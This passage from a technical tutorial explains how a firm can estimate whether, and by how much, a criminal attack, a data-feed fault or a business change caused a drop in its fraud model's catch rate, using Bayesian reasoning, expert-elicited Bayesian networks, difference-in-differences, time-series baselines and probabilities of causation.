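Odds of 1.47 to 1 mean a probability of 1.47 / 2.47, or about 60%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 4,000 falls, 200 involve an attack and 3,800 don't. Probing queries precede 120 of the attack cases and 190 of the others. Of those, 84 attack cases and 57 others also had no recent release, so attacks account for 84 of the 141 falls that fit the evidence. Based on the probing queries alone, an attack would be less likely than not (120 of 310 cases), because falls without an attack are so much more common.

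The answer depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1.47 to 1 | 60% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 7 to 1 | 88% |

In every row, the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by 28. The security team and the data engineers may never agree on a prior, but they can agree on this factor and use it to update their own priors. Anyone whose prior is above about 3.4% (odds of 1 to 28) should now think an attack is more likely than not.

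Evidence can also make an attack less probable. Suppose the engineers find the broken feed that afternoon, and feeds fail in 40% of ordinary falls but 8% of those that involve an attack. Dividing 8% by 40% gives a ratio of 0.2, which lowers the odds to 0.29 and the probability to 23%. An attack is still possible, but the firm needs it less as an explanation for the fall. Some evidence is strong enough to outweigh all of this. If investigators can link missed frauds to one group in half of attack cases and in one in 1,000 other cases, finding a link multiplies the odds by 500 and raises the probability to over 99%.

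### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each kind of case. Among ordinary falls, for instance, probing queries must be equally common whether or not there was a recent release.

That may well be false. Many shops stop releasing software in the weeks before Christmas, when thieves are also busy trying out stolen cards. Suppose 90% of the ordinary falls with probing queries also had no recent release, compared with 30% of ordinary falls in general. The firm then has to calculate the second ratio among cases that already show the first piece of evidence:

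(1/19) × 12 × (70/90) ≈ 0.49

The probability of an attack is 33% instead of 60%. This is lower than the 39% based on the probing queries alone, so the absence of a release, which had seemed to support an attack, is now slight evidence against one.

The error is larger when two pieces of evidence reflect the same fact. One monitoring tool might flag near-identical payments, and another repeated attempts from one device. If the same probing queries trigger both alarms, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 39%. An investigator who counts the alarms separately, each at a ratio of 12, gets 88%.

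Ideally, the firm would count how often the whole combination of evidence occurs in each kind of case, but few firms have enough past cases to do this. A cruder method is to group related pieces of evidence and use only the strongest piece in each group.

### Where the prior can come from

The firm can start by estimating the prior from its own incident records. If they list 40 past falls and two involved attacks, the prior is 5%. But two cases are very few, so a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Using those limits as priors with the same evidence gives probabilities of 15% and 85%, and the firm should report that range along with the 60%.

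A firm with no recorded attacks shouldn't use a prior of zero, because no evidence could raise it. One common adjustment is to add one imaginary attack and one imaginary ordinary fall to the count. With no attacks in 40 falls, that gives 1/42, or about 2.4%.

Records also tend to understate attacks. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams*, cite a book on industrial control systems for the claim that staff often diagnose an attack as a technical failure at first. They suggest this happens because failures are far more common and many operators believe that nobody would target their facility. If nobody corrects the diagnosis, the attack enters the records as a fault, which makes the next attack look less likely.

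Software can repeat this error. *A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures*, by Abbas, Chockalingam and colleagues, describes a desktop program for control rooms that calculates its priors from a database of past attacks and failures. Operators don't have to update the figures by hand, but any attack that somebody filed as a failure will lower the prior probability of an attack.

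The fraud firm can estimate the size of this error by reopening some old cases. Suppose it randomly picks 19 of the 38 falls that have no recorded attack and finds that one did involve an attack. Then probably about two of the 38 did, which, with the two recorded attacks, makes four in 40 falls. With a prior of 10%, the probability of an attack given the evidence is 76%.

A security team's caseload has the opposite bias, because the team sees only the falls that already looked suspicious. If it investigated only falls that followed probing queries, then by the figures above, 39% of its cases would involve attacks, although attacks contribute to only 5% of all falls. The 39% is a good prior for those cases, but it already accounts for the probing queries. A team that starts from 39% and multiplies the odds by 12 for the queries and 2.33 for the missing release counts the queries twice and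 arrives at 95% instead of 60%.

Public incident databases are an even less reliable source of priors, because they contain only what people noticed and chose to report. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* starts from security incidents and *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* starts from faults, so neither can show what share of performance drops are due to attacks. Databases are more useful for finding out which kinds of attack occur.

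The likelihood ratios have similar problems. With only two past attacks, the firm could have found probing queries before none, half or all of them, so the 60% figure for attacks must come from another source. The 5% figure for ordinary falls may be too low if staff search for probing queries only when they already suspect an attack. If such queries precede 20% of ordinary falls, their likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 12, and the probability of an attack drops from 60% to 27%.

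### Asking experts about floodgates

When records are missing or secret, investigators can ask people who know the system. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021), a study of Dutch floodgates, is the most detailed attempt to do this for attacks and faults.

In the study, a sensor reports the wrong water level, and the operator notices that it doesn't match a physical scale. A wrong reading can make the gate close needlessly and delay cargo ships, or make it open and cause a flood. Replacing the sensor is the right response if it is broken, but it won't remove an attacker's access to the system. Chockalingam and colleagues first looked for data, but experts in the sector told them that there had been few or no cyberattacks on these systems, and the existing records of attacks and failures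 were too sensitive to share.

They therefore built a Bayesian network from expert judgement. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on those that point to it. When an operator enters what is known about some variables, software uses Bayes' rule to update the others. This one has three layers:

- The top layer contains contributing factors, conditions that existed before the problem, such as easy physical access to the sensor or poor maintenance.
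- The middle layer is the cause of the wrong readings, which is either an attack or a technical failure.
- The bottom layer contains nine test results, such as whether a second sensor is also wrong, whether there is suspicious traffic on the control network, and whether the sensor works properly after cleaning.

The factors and tests came from a workshop with five experts and a questionnaire with nine usable responses, five from people who worked in security, two from people in safety and two from people in both. The researchers sorted the suggestions into 14 factors. With 14 yes-or-no factors pointing to the cause, the network would have needed a probability of attack for each of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The researchers reduced the 14 factors to eight by grouping similar ones. For example, exposure to severe weather, to passing ships and to marine growth became one factor, an exposed location.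 Five experts reviewed the result and suggested no changes.

Eight factors still have 256 combinations, and nobody can sensibly answer 256 questions about combinations they have never seen. The researchers therefore used a formula that needs only nine numbers.

### The DeMorgan model

The DeMorgan model assumes that each factor acts on its own and either promotes or inhibits one of two outcomes. In the floodgate network that outcome is an attack, so a factor that points to technical failure counts as inhibiting. The formula is

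P(attack) = [1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …] × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Each v is the probability that a promoting factor, acting alone, makes an attack the cause. Each d is the probability that an inhibiting factor prevents that result. The leak is the probability of an attack when none of the listed factors is present, and it covers reasons for an attack that nobody listed. The formula includes only the factors present in the case.

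Take a leak of 0.05, two promoting factors of 0.4 and 0.3, and one inhibiting factor of 0.5. The probability that neither the leak nor either promoting factor produces an attack is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40. Without the inhibiting factor, the probability of an attack would therefore be 0.60. The inhibiting factor halves it:

(1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.30

In the floodgate network, five factors promote an attack: easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, outdated firmware and no checks on the sensor's data. Three factors inhibit one: poor maintenance, an exposed location and no shielding against electromagnetic interference. Chockalingam and colleagues published some of the resulting probabilities. Those below apply when all five promoting factors are present and the operator has not yet entered any test results.

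| Inhibiting factors present | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| No shielding | 38% |
| Poor maintenance | 24% |
| Exposed location | 24% |
| All three | 2% |

### The ten experts

Ten experts on the safety or security of Dutch water systems estimated the probabilities, five in a workshop and five through an online questionnaire. Seven of them had more than five years of experience. In the workshop, the experts answered alone and then discussed their differences, but the researchers did not ask them to agree. They marked their answers on a scale that paired percentages with words, and the questionnaire offered the same points as options. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks*, recommend combining such scales with DeMorgan models so that experts answer fewer and easier questions.

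Each probability in the network is the plain average of the experts' answers:

P = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

The researchers gave all ten experts equal weight. Four experts left at least one question without a usable answer, and the researchers averaged the remaining answers to those questions. An average can hide disagreement, since five answers of 5% and five of 95% average 50%, just as ten answers of 50% do. The researchers published the spread of answers for five variables, and the answers were fairly close for most of them. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the experts worked in the same small sector and some had recruited others, so they may well have shared mistaken assumptions.

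*Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems*, the doctoral thesis behind the study (Chockalingam, 2020), reports that the workshop covered 41 probabilities in 30 to 45 minutes, or about a minute each. That total matches 14 probabilities for the original factors, nine for the cause and two for each of the nine tests. A minute is enough to estimate how often a sensor is easy to reach, but it is very little time to judge how probable an attack would be if one weakness were present, seven other factors were absent and no unlisted cause were at work.

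### The two scenarios

Chockalingam and colleagues demonstrated the network on two invented cases. In the first, the sensor and its cable are hard for strangers to reach, but the sensor is poorly maintained and exposed to marine growth. The cable has deteriorated, and the sensor reads correctly after cleaning. The network gives technical failure as the most likely cause. In the second case, the sensor is well maintained and sheltered but easy to reach, and another sensor is also wrong. The network gives an attack as the most likely cause.

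Both results are sensible, but they were almost certain from the start because the researchers chose evidence that the experts had already linked to one cause or the other. The scenarios therefore show only that the network reflects the experts' judgments. To find out whether those judgments were right, somebody would have to run the network on incidents with a known cause, preferably ones with mixed evidence.

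In a smaller example in Chockalingam's thesis, the factors alone imply a 68% probability of an attack, and two test results raise it to 97.306%. All the inputs were made up to illustrate the method, so the precision of that result is meaningless.

### Weaknesses of the floodgate network

The floodgate study had no data on attacks, and nobody tested the network on real incidents or even on a realistic test system. Chockalingam and colleagues acknowledge this and say further testing would be needed to show how much operators should trust the results. They also limit the probabilities to one type of Dutch floodgate at one level of threat. The study does show that a small group of experts can quickly supply all the numbers such a network needs.

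The cause variable allows only one cause at a time. If an attacker changes the readings of a sensor that is also failing, the operator has to choose between two incomplete answers. The 2019 version of the method had a third option, "others", for causes such as an employee putting the sensor in the wrong place. The floodgate network no longer includes this option, perhaps because the DeMorgan model works only with binary variables, so human error has to count as either an attack or a technical failure.

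Some of the probabilities are also hard to believe. The network gives 97% for an attack on a sensor with five common weaknesses and no maintenance problems, in a sector whose experts knew of few or no attacks. The way the formula combines promoting factors may be part of the reason. In the small example above, a factor of 0.4 means that attacks through that weakness are two-thirds as common as failures (0.4 / 0.6). The factor of 0.3 adds attacks 0.43 times as common as failures, and the leak adds 0.05. If these attacks add up while failures stay as common as before, there are 1.15 attacks for every failure, and the probability of an attack is 53%. The DeMorgan formula gives 60%, and the difference becomes more serious as weaknesses accumulate.

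The question used to find d for an inhibiting factor has a different problem. The researchers asked how probable a technical failure would be if only that factor were present, but in the formula, d is how far the factor reduces the probability of an attack that was otherwise likely. In the small example, the probability of an attack with only the inhibiting factor present is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so an expert who understood the model perfectly would answer 97.5%, although d is 0.5. Using 0.975 as d would reduce the final result from 30% to 1.5%.

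This seems to have affected the real network. The published table implies that d is about 0.75 for poor maintenance, 0.75 for an exposed location and 0.61 for missing shielding. If these values come from the experts' average answers, the experts gave an attack a probability of 25% to 39% even with no promoting factor present. In that case, the network's result would contradict their answers, because it would be only 25% to 39% of the leak. A better question would describe a case in which an attack is likely, add the inhibiting factor, and ask how much less likely the attack has become. Chockalingam notes that the model's developers measured inhibiting factors similarly, relative to factors that promote the outcome.

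The tests are assumed to be independent in the same way as in the fraud firm's calculation. Each test in the network depends only on the cause, so the software in effect multiplies nine likelihood ratios. A misconfigured switch, for example, could easily cause both suspicious network traffic and odd behaviour in other components, but the software would count them as separate evidence.

### A network for the fraud model

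The fraud firm could build a similar network, and should involve both its security team and its data engineers. The 2019 paper by Chockalingam and colleagues suggests starting with a fishbone diagram, in which possible causes branch off a line leading to the problem, and adding useful tests on the other side of the problem. People who have never seen a Bayesian network can then suggest and correct entries. The fraud firm's entries might look like this.

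| Layer | Pointing to an attack | Pointing to a fault or business change |
|---|---|---|
| Factors present before the fall | The site allows unlimited trial payments; it tells customers why a payment failed; the goods are easy to resell; new training labels get no review | The feed has no check for missing data; the firm has just changed the software or retrained the model; a new market has opened |
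| Test results after the fall | Probing queries came first; only the frauds have changed; a model with different features rejects frauds that the deployed one accepts; the missed frauds share accounts | The catch rate is low only where feed data are missing; performance recovers on servers that went back to the old version; adjusting for the mix of customers removes much of the fall |

The cause layer needs separate yes-or-no variables for attack, fault and business change, since more than one can be true. The new market should have arrows to both business change and attack, because it is a business change that may also attract criminals. The DeMorgan model in the floodgate study could not represent this, because each factor in that model has to make an attack either more or less likely. The firm should also add arrows between tests that tend to agree, or merge those tests.

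The fraud firm can stage attacks against a copy of its model and count how often each trace appears. In the floodgate study, Chockalingam and colleagues considered exercises in which one team attacks a system and another defends it, but the Netherlands had no suitable test system. If probing queries appear in 18 of 30 staged attacks, the firm can estimate their probability in a real attack at 60%, with a standard error of about nine points, provided that real criminals behave like its staff. For the other half of the ratio, the probability of probing queries when the cause is ordinary, it can check how often they preceded past falls that had ordinary causes. The prior still has to come from records or judgement, because the firm itself chooses how many attacks to stage.

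## Estimating how much of the fall the attack caused

The fraud firm could be almost certain that criminals attacked its model and still not know whether the attack lowered its catch rate by one percentage point or ten. To find out, it has to estimate the baseline B, which is what the web catch rate would have been in the latest week without the attack and with everything else unchanged. The attack's share of the fall is then (B − 78) / 12. The firm can estimate B by replaying the week without the attack, comparing the web channel with the app, projecting the earlier trend, or predicting the web channel's performance from related data series.

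### Replay with the attack removed

The simplest replay drops the campaign's frauds and recalculates the catch rate. In the latest week, the model missed 76 of the 100 campaign frauds and 144 of the other 900. It caught 756 of those 900, or 84%. If B is 84, the attack caused 6 points of the fall, or half of it.

Dropping the frauds assumes that without the campaign the criminals would have committed no fraud, or frauds as easy to catch as everyone else's. If they were using hijacked accounts, which the model handles badly even when nobody disguises the payments, part of the damage came from the accounts rather than the disguise. The firm can avoid this assumption by reconstructing each campaign fraud as it would have looked without the disguise and running these versions through the current model. If the model catches 84 of the 100, B is again 84.

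To restore the frauds to their original versions, the firm should undo the criminals' changes in every campaign fraud, including those that succeeded first time. It should not rely only on the criminals' first attempts, made before they changed any details. The firm recognises these as first attempts because the model blocked them, so if it uses only these, the model will catch all 100 restored frauds, B will come out at 85.6, and the attack will seem to have caused a fall of 7.6 points.

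The feed also has to stay broken during the replay. The baseline keeps every cause except the attack, so the model must receive the same default or outdated values it received on the day. If an engineer fills in the missing data, B will rise, and the estimate of the attack's effect will wrongly include the effect of the outage.

The largest error usually comes from misidentifying the attack inputs.

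| Frauds the firm removes | Misses among the rest | B | Apparent cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 campaign frauds | 144 of 900 | 84.0% | 6.0 points |
| 80 of the 100, found at random | 159 of 920 | 82.7% | 4.7 points |
| All 100, plus 30 ordinary frauds picked at random | 139 of 870 | 84.0% | 6.0 points |
| All 100, plus 30 ordinary frauds that the model missed | 114 of 870 | 86.9% | 8.9 points |

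Overlooking part of the campaign makes the attack's effect look smaller. Wrongly including ordinary frauds doesn't change the estimate on average if they are a random selection, but they rarely are. Analysts look for the campaign among the frauds the model missed, so the ordinary frauds they include by mistake are mostly missed ones, and removing those makes the attack's effect look bigger. To prevent this, the firm should use evidence such as shared accounts and devices to decide which frauds belong to the campaign, without looking at whether the model caught them.

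Dropping the attack's inputs also measures only the direct damage. Suppose the campaign's traffic had overloaded the web servers, so other payments went to a cruder backup model. The extra misses among those payments would stay in the baseline, even though the attack caused them.

### Retraining without the poisoned data

If the attack poisoned the training data, the firm has to retrain the model without the poisoned records and compare the two models on the same inputs. This works only if the firm finds nearly all of the poisoned records. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training images by adding a small white patch to each and changing its label. A model trained on these images misclassified any image with the patch. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on images with the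 patch did not improve until they had removed at least 80% of the poisoned images.

The poison caused the whole problem in this experiment, but an investigator who found half of the poisoned images, retrained without them and saw no recovery might conclude that it was harmless. The result depends on the type of poison, though. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as they removed more of the false labels.

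Some methods edit the trained model instead of retraining it. One removed the effect of the white patch when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. However, it lowered accuracy on other images in one dataset by about nine points, and it failed completely on the swapped labels. The method may be useful for repairing a model, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much harm the attack did, because the edit itself can lower accuracy. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, every record identified as poisoned really was poisoned, so the results don't show what happens when investigators also flag clean records.

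Two models trained on the same data still differ slightly, because training involves random choices. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured this for OLMo 2, an open language model. It compared a run trained with added texts against two runs without them, one otherwise identical and one that also took its data in a different random order. Both comparisons gave an average effect of 0.0221 on a scale of how well the model predicts text. On texts that neither comparison run was trained on, those two runs differed by only 0.0001 on average, but the difference typically varied by 0.0075 from one text to another. Random variation therefore has little effect on an average over many cases, but it can mislead anyone who looks at a single one.

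The study also used an earlier version of the model, saved before that stage of training, as the reference. With this reference, a test needed 87 pairs of texts to detect the effect reliably, compared with 14 for the retrained model and 13 for the exact match. The fraud firm would have a similar problem if it used last month's model as a convenient substitute for a clean retrained one, because last month's model also lacks everything legitimate that the current model has learned since.

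### Comparing with traffic the attack could not reach

The campaign used only the web channel, so the app shows what the same model did over the same weeks without it. The app's catch rate fell from 90% to 84%. If the web channel would have fallen equally far without the campaign, then

cost of the attack = (90 − 78) − (90 − 84) = 12 − 6 = 6 points

Economists call this method difference in differences. The analyst chooses exposed and unexposed traffic, measures performance on both before and after the attack began, and subtracts the unexposed fall from the exposed one. This gives a value of 84 for B, the same as in the replay.

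Six points is only an estimate. With 1,000 frauds in each of the four groups (web and app, before and after), the standard error is

√[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 1,000] ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 10.3 points, which is 14% to 86% of the 12-point fall. The firm can say that the campaign did some damage, but not whether it did most of it. Using ten earlier weeks instead of one for the "before" figures would narrow the interval only to about 2.5 to 9.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the latest week. Four weeks of data on both sides would halve its width, if the campaign lasted that long.

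Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats every fraud as independent. If the gap between the channels varies from week to week anyway, a change of six points is less unusual than it looks. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan studied this problem in evaluations of new laws. They suggest pretending that a law took effect at times when it didn't and recording the "effects" that appear. The fraud firm can do the same with pairs of ordinary weeks from the past year. If the gap changed by six points or more in one pair out of ten, the comparison is weak evidence that the attack did any damage.

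The key assumption is that without the attack both channels would have fallen equally, which economists call parallel trends. It fails if the other causes affected one channel more. The new market supplies 30% of web frauds, which by itself lowers the web channel's performance by 3 points. If it supplied only 10% of app frauds, it would lower the app's by 1 point. The web channel would then have fallen 2 points further than the app even without an attack, so the attack caused 4 points of the fall instead of 6. Any problem that affected only the website, such as a checkout bug, would also be counted as attack damage.

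Whether the assumption holds can also depend on the scale of measurement, the subject of *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020). The fraud firm avoids this problem because both channels started at 90%. Suppose the app had instead started at 95% and fallen to 92%. Its catch rate fell by 3 points, and the same drop on the web would put B at 87 and attribute 9 points of the fall to the attack. But the app's misses rose from 5% to 8%, a factor of 1.6. If web misses had grown by the same factor, from 10% to 16%, B would be 84 and the attack would account for 6 points. These figures don't show which estimate is right. The firm could check which measure moved in parallel across the two channels during earlier disruptions and, if that doesn't settle it, report both estimates.

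### The WannaCry attack on English hospitals

A search found no studies that apply any of these methods to an attack on a deployed AI system. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) estimates in advance how likely an attack is to succeed and go undetected, so that an operator can choose the safer model. It doesn't estimate how much of a past fall in performance an attack caused.

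The closest security example comes from hospitals. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands a ransom, infected 34 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared daily activity at infected and non-infected trusts before, during and after the week of the attack.

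Total admissions across all trusts were no different from normal that week, so an investigator with only the national figures might have concluded that the attack had no effect. Compared with the non-infected trusts, however, each infected trust had about 13 fewer admissions a day (95% interval 3.5 to 22.1), a fall of about 6%, and cancelled about 50% more outpatient appointments. The gap in admissions did not appear in the weeks before or after the attack, so the infected trusts were probably not just following a different trend.

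Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption, because they shared systems with infected trusts or had taken precautions. If the comparison group included them, as the name "non-infected" suggests, its activity was lower than it would have been without the attack, and the estimate understates the damage. However, five infected trusts diverted emergency ambulances to other hospitals. Any patients who moved from an infected trust to one in the comparison group count twice in the difference, once as a loss and once as a gain, which exaggerates the damage to patients' access to care.

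*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) shows how strong such spillovers can be. During a month-long attack on one healthcare organisation, two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked had more ambulance arrivals, longer waits and more patients who left without being seen, so they would have made a poor comparison group.

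The fraud firm should likewise check whether the attack changed the app's catch rate. If criminals who failed on the website moved to the app, the attack lowered the app's catch rate too, so B is too low and the firm will underestimate the damage. If skilled thieves left the app to join the campaign, the app's remaining frauds became easier to catch, and the firm will overestimate the damage.

### Projecting the earlier trend

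A firm with only one channel has no unexposed traffic, but it can still project the channel's own past into the period of the attack. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the steps using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They first decide what kind of change to expect, such as a sudden drop or a gradual decline. Then they fit a model to the whole series:

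Y_t = β₀ + β₁ × T + β₂ × X_t + β₃ × (T − T₀) × X_t

Y_t is the outcome, T is the time since the series began, T₀ is the date of the intervention, and X_t is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The first two terms describe the old trend, which is the baseline. β₂ is the sudden change at T₀, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. The original tutorial used T instead of T − T₀ in the last term, which gives β₂ a different meaning. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected this. Using 59 months of data and allowing only for a sudden change, they found that hospital admissions for acute heart problems were about 11% lower after the ban than the earlier trend predicted.

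Investigators should choose both the lag and the type of change before looking at the outcome. The model also has to account for seasonal patterns and autocorrelation.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the attack. This is false for the fraud firm, because the feed and the new market also lowered its web catch rate. If that rate had been steady at 90% for a year, the projected baseline would be 90%, and the method would attribute all 12 points of the fall to the campaign. More data from earlier years would only make this wrong estimate more precise, because the old trend contains no information about what else happened this month.

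*When all computers shut down*, a study of a ransomware attack on a hospital, compared the eight weeks after the attack with the same period in 2019, leaving out 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. That was sensible, but a 2019 baseline still assumes that nothing else important had changed since then.

Researchers disagree about how often the method goes wrong in practice. In *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, Baicker and Svoronos (2019) reanalysed a randomised experiment in Oregon, which had shown that giving people public health insurance increased their visits to emergency departments. When they ignored the control group and projected the insured group's earlier trend instead, they estimated a large, statistically significant fall in visits, and the usual corrections didn't help. But they also describe earlier comparisons by other researchers, covering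 nine health programmes, in which the projected trend mostly agreed with the randomised result in all but one case. Adding a comparison group corrected the estimate in that case.

A record of eight successes in nine is encouraging for planned programmes, whose organisers usually know what else is going on, but less so for an investigator who turned to the data because something had gone wrong. The Oregon case is especially worrying for such an investigator because nothing in the series itself showed the error.

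The fraud firm can still use the method if the causes began on different dates. If the new market was already open when the feed failed on the 10th, and the campaign began on the 12th, the catch rate on the two days in between reflects every cause except the campaign. Those days contain about 286 web frauds, so a rate of 84% would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The firm can also compare the catch rate before and after the campaign ends. If the campaign stops while the feed is still down and the rate rises from 78% to 84%, the attack was lowering it by 6 points. Lopez Bernal and colleagues likewise recommend using a comparison series, or a period after the intervention is withdrawn, if other events might interfere.

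### Predicting the web channel from related series

A single comparison channel may be a poor match, but a weighted mixture of several series may do better. Economists call such a mixture a synthetic control. In its original form, the weights are never negative and add up to one. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed a more flexible version at Google, which combines the related series with the target's own history. For the fraud firm, a simple version would be

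web rate in week t = level in week t + β₁ × app rate in week t + β₂ × another retailer's rate in week t + noise

where the level drifts slowly at random. The method works in four steps.

1. Choose series that the attack could not have affected but that used to move with the web catch rate.
2. Estimate the weights from the period before the attack. The software tries many combinations of series and averages over them, so the result doesn't hang on one choice.
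3. Put in what those series actually did during the attack, and simulate the web channel's rate many times.
4. Subtract the observed rate from each simulated rate. The spread of the differences gives an interval for the attack's cost.

Unlike a projected trend, this baseline reflects other events during the attack if they also affected the related series. The interval widens as the attack goes on because a forecast becomes less reliable the further it extends.

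Brodersen and colleagues checked the method against a real experiment. An advertiser showed adverts for six weeks in 95 of 190 American regions, chosen at random within matched pairs. A conventional analysis found about 84,700 extra clicks. The method estimated 88,400 using the other regions as controls, and 85,900 using only web searches related to the advertiser's industry. In the regions without adverts, it estimated an effect of 2%, with an interval of −6% to 10%, so it correctly detected no effect.

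These results are impressive, but an advert's effect is easier to estimate than an attack's, because the advertiser planned the campaign and chose the regions at random, while criminals choose their target. If criminals picked the website because its checks were already getting weaker, its performance would have fallen further than the related series predict even without the attack. The comparison with the app has the same weakness.

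The method can also miss small effects. In simulations with six months of data after the change, it missed about 90% of effects of 1% or less but found most effects of 25%. The fraud firm's six points are about 7% of 84%, which is between those sizes. The firm can find out how small an effect it could detect by applying the method to a past date when nothing happened and checking the interval's width.

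The method assumes that the attack did not affect the related series and that the old relation between the series still holds. If the attack affected them too, the method underestimates its effect, as a simple comparison would. In simulations by Brodersen and colleagues, the estimates quickly became much less accurate after the relation began to shift three times as fast partway through.

The fraud firm's month contains just such a break. Suppose the past year's data give the app a weight of 0.6 and a retailer that buys the same data feed a weight of 0.4, with the level at zero. The retailer's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 87% because of the feed, so

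B = 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 87 = 85.2

and the attack seems to have cost 7.2 points. But the retailer didn't enter the new market. The weights were right for last year, when the two firms had similar customers, and they now make the baseline too high. The firm should either drop the retailer or adjust the web and app rates for the new mix of customers before it fits the model.

### From the total to a single missed fraud

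A cardholder who lost money, or an insurer, may care less about the average than about whether the attack caused one particular fraud to get through. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. Here, it is the probability that the model would have caught a campaign fraud it missed if the criminals had not disguised it.

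The model missed 76% of the campaign frauds, and would have missed 16% of them without the disguise. Tian and Pearl's formula gives a lower and an upper limit:

lower limit = (0.76 − 0.16) / 0.76 ≈ 0.79

upper limit = min(0.76, 1 − 0.16) / 0.76 = 1

The attack was therefore a necessary cause of a given missed campaign fraud with a probability between 79% and 100%.

Of the 100 campaign frauds, the model missed 76, and it would have missed 16 without the disguise. If all 16 are among the 76, the disguise caused the other 60 misses, which is 79% of the 76. But a disguise can backfire, for example by using an odd amount that attracts attention. If the 16 are all among the 24 frauds that the model caught, the disguise caused all 76 misses. The frequencies alone don't determine how many of the 76 would have got through anyway, so the share caused by the disguise could be anywhere from 79% to 100%.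 Under the assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that the disguise never helped the model catch a fraud, the share is 79%.

Both limits also assume no confounding, which here means that the campaign frauds would have been as easy to catch as the others if nobody had disguised them. If the criminals used hijacked accounts, and the model would have missed 40% of their frauds even without the disguise, the lower limit drops to (0.76 − 0.40) / 0.76, or 47%, and the upper limit to 0.60 / 0.76, or 79%. Replaying the frauds with the disguise removed is the best way to find out whether the model would have missed 16% or 40% of them. With 100 campaign frauds and 900 others, sampling error could also put the original lower limit of 79% off by about four points either way.

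Courts often ask whether an exposure at least doubled the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl show that if it more than doubled the risk, and there was no confounding, the probability of necessity is over 50%. The disguise multiplied the risk of a miss by 4.75, so it easily passes this test. A cause that fails the test may still have a probability of necessity over 50%, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

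In the same paper, Tian and Pearl use a lawsuit with invented figures to show how far the average effect can be from the answer in a single case. In a randomised trial, a drug raises deaths only from 14 to 16 per 1,000 patients. Comparing those rates suggests that only one in eight of the people who died after taking the drug would have survived without it. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the 28 deaths among non-users account for all of them. Sampling error aside, both of the users who died would therefore have survived without the drug. In real cases too, combining an experiment with records of what actually happened can settle more than either does alone.

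*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) argues that even partial knowledge of how the cause works can also narrow the limits. The fraud firm has much of this knowledge because it owns the model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the firm can reconstruct the disputed payment without the disguise and run it through the model again with the feed still down. If the model catches it, the disguise was necessary for the fraud to be missed. This conclusion depends on how accurately the firm guesses what the undisguised payment would have looked like.

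The attack share is 60 of the 120 extra misses, or 50%, which differs from these probabilities. The attack was necessary for 79% to 100% of the missed campaign frauds, but for only 60 to 76 of all 220 missed web frauds, or 27% to 35%. A lawyer, a fraud manager and an engineer could each correctly quote a different one of these figures. The figures for different causes need not add up to 100%, because some frauds may have needed both the criminals' disguise and the feed outage to get through, and those count towards both causes.

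## Dividing the fall among causes that act together

Many of the campaign's frauds got through only because the criminals had disguised them while the data feed was down. The feed supplied each customer's payment history, and the campaign used accounts with almost no history. The model would have caught most of the disguised payments if either the feed had been working or the criminals had not disguised them. When a fraud needs two causes to succeed, it isn't obvious how much of the loss to attribute to each.

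### The loss from every combination

The fraud firm can replay the latest week with each of the three causes present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. In each replay, it leaves the feed empty or fills in the missing data, keeps the criminals' disguise or undoes it, and uses the current mix of customers or the old one.

| Causes at work | Catch rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 |
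| Business change | 87% | 3 |
| Fault | 87% | 3 |
| Attack | 88% | 2 |
| Business change and fault | 84% | 6 |
| Business change and attack | 85% | 5 |
| Fault and attack | 81% | 9 |
| All three | 78% | 12 |

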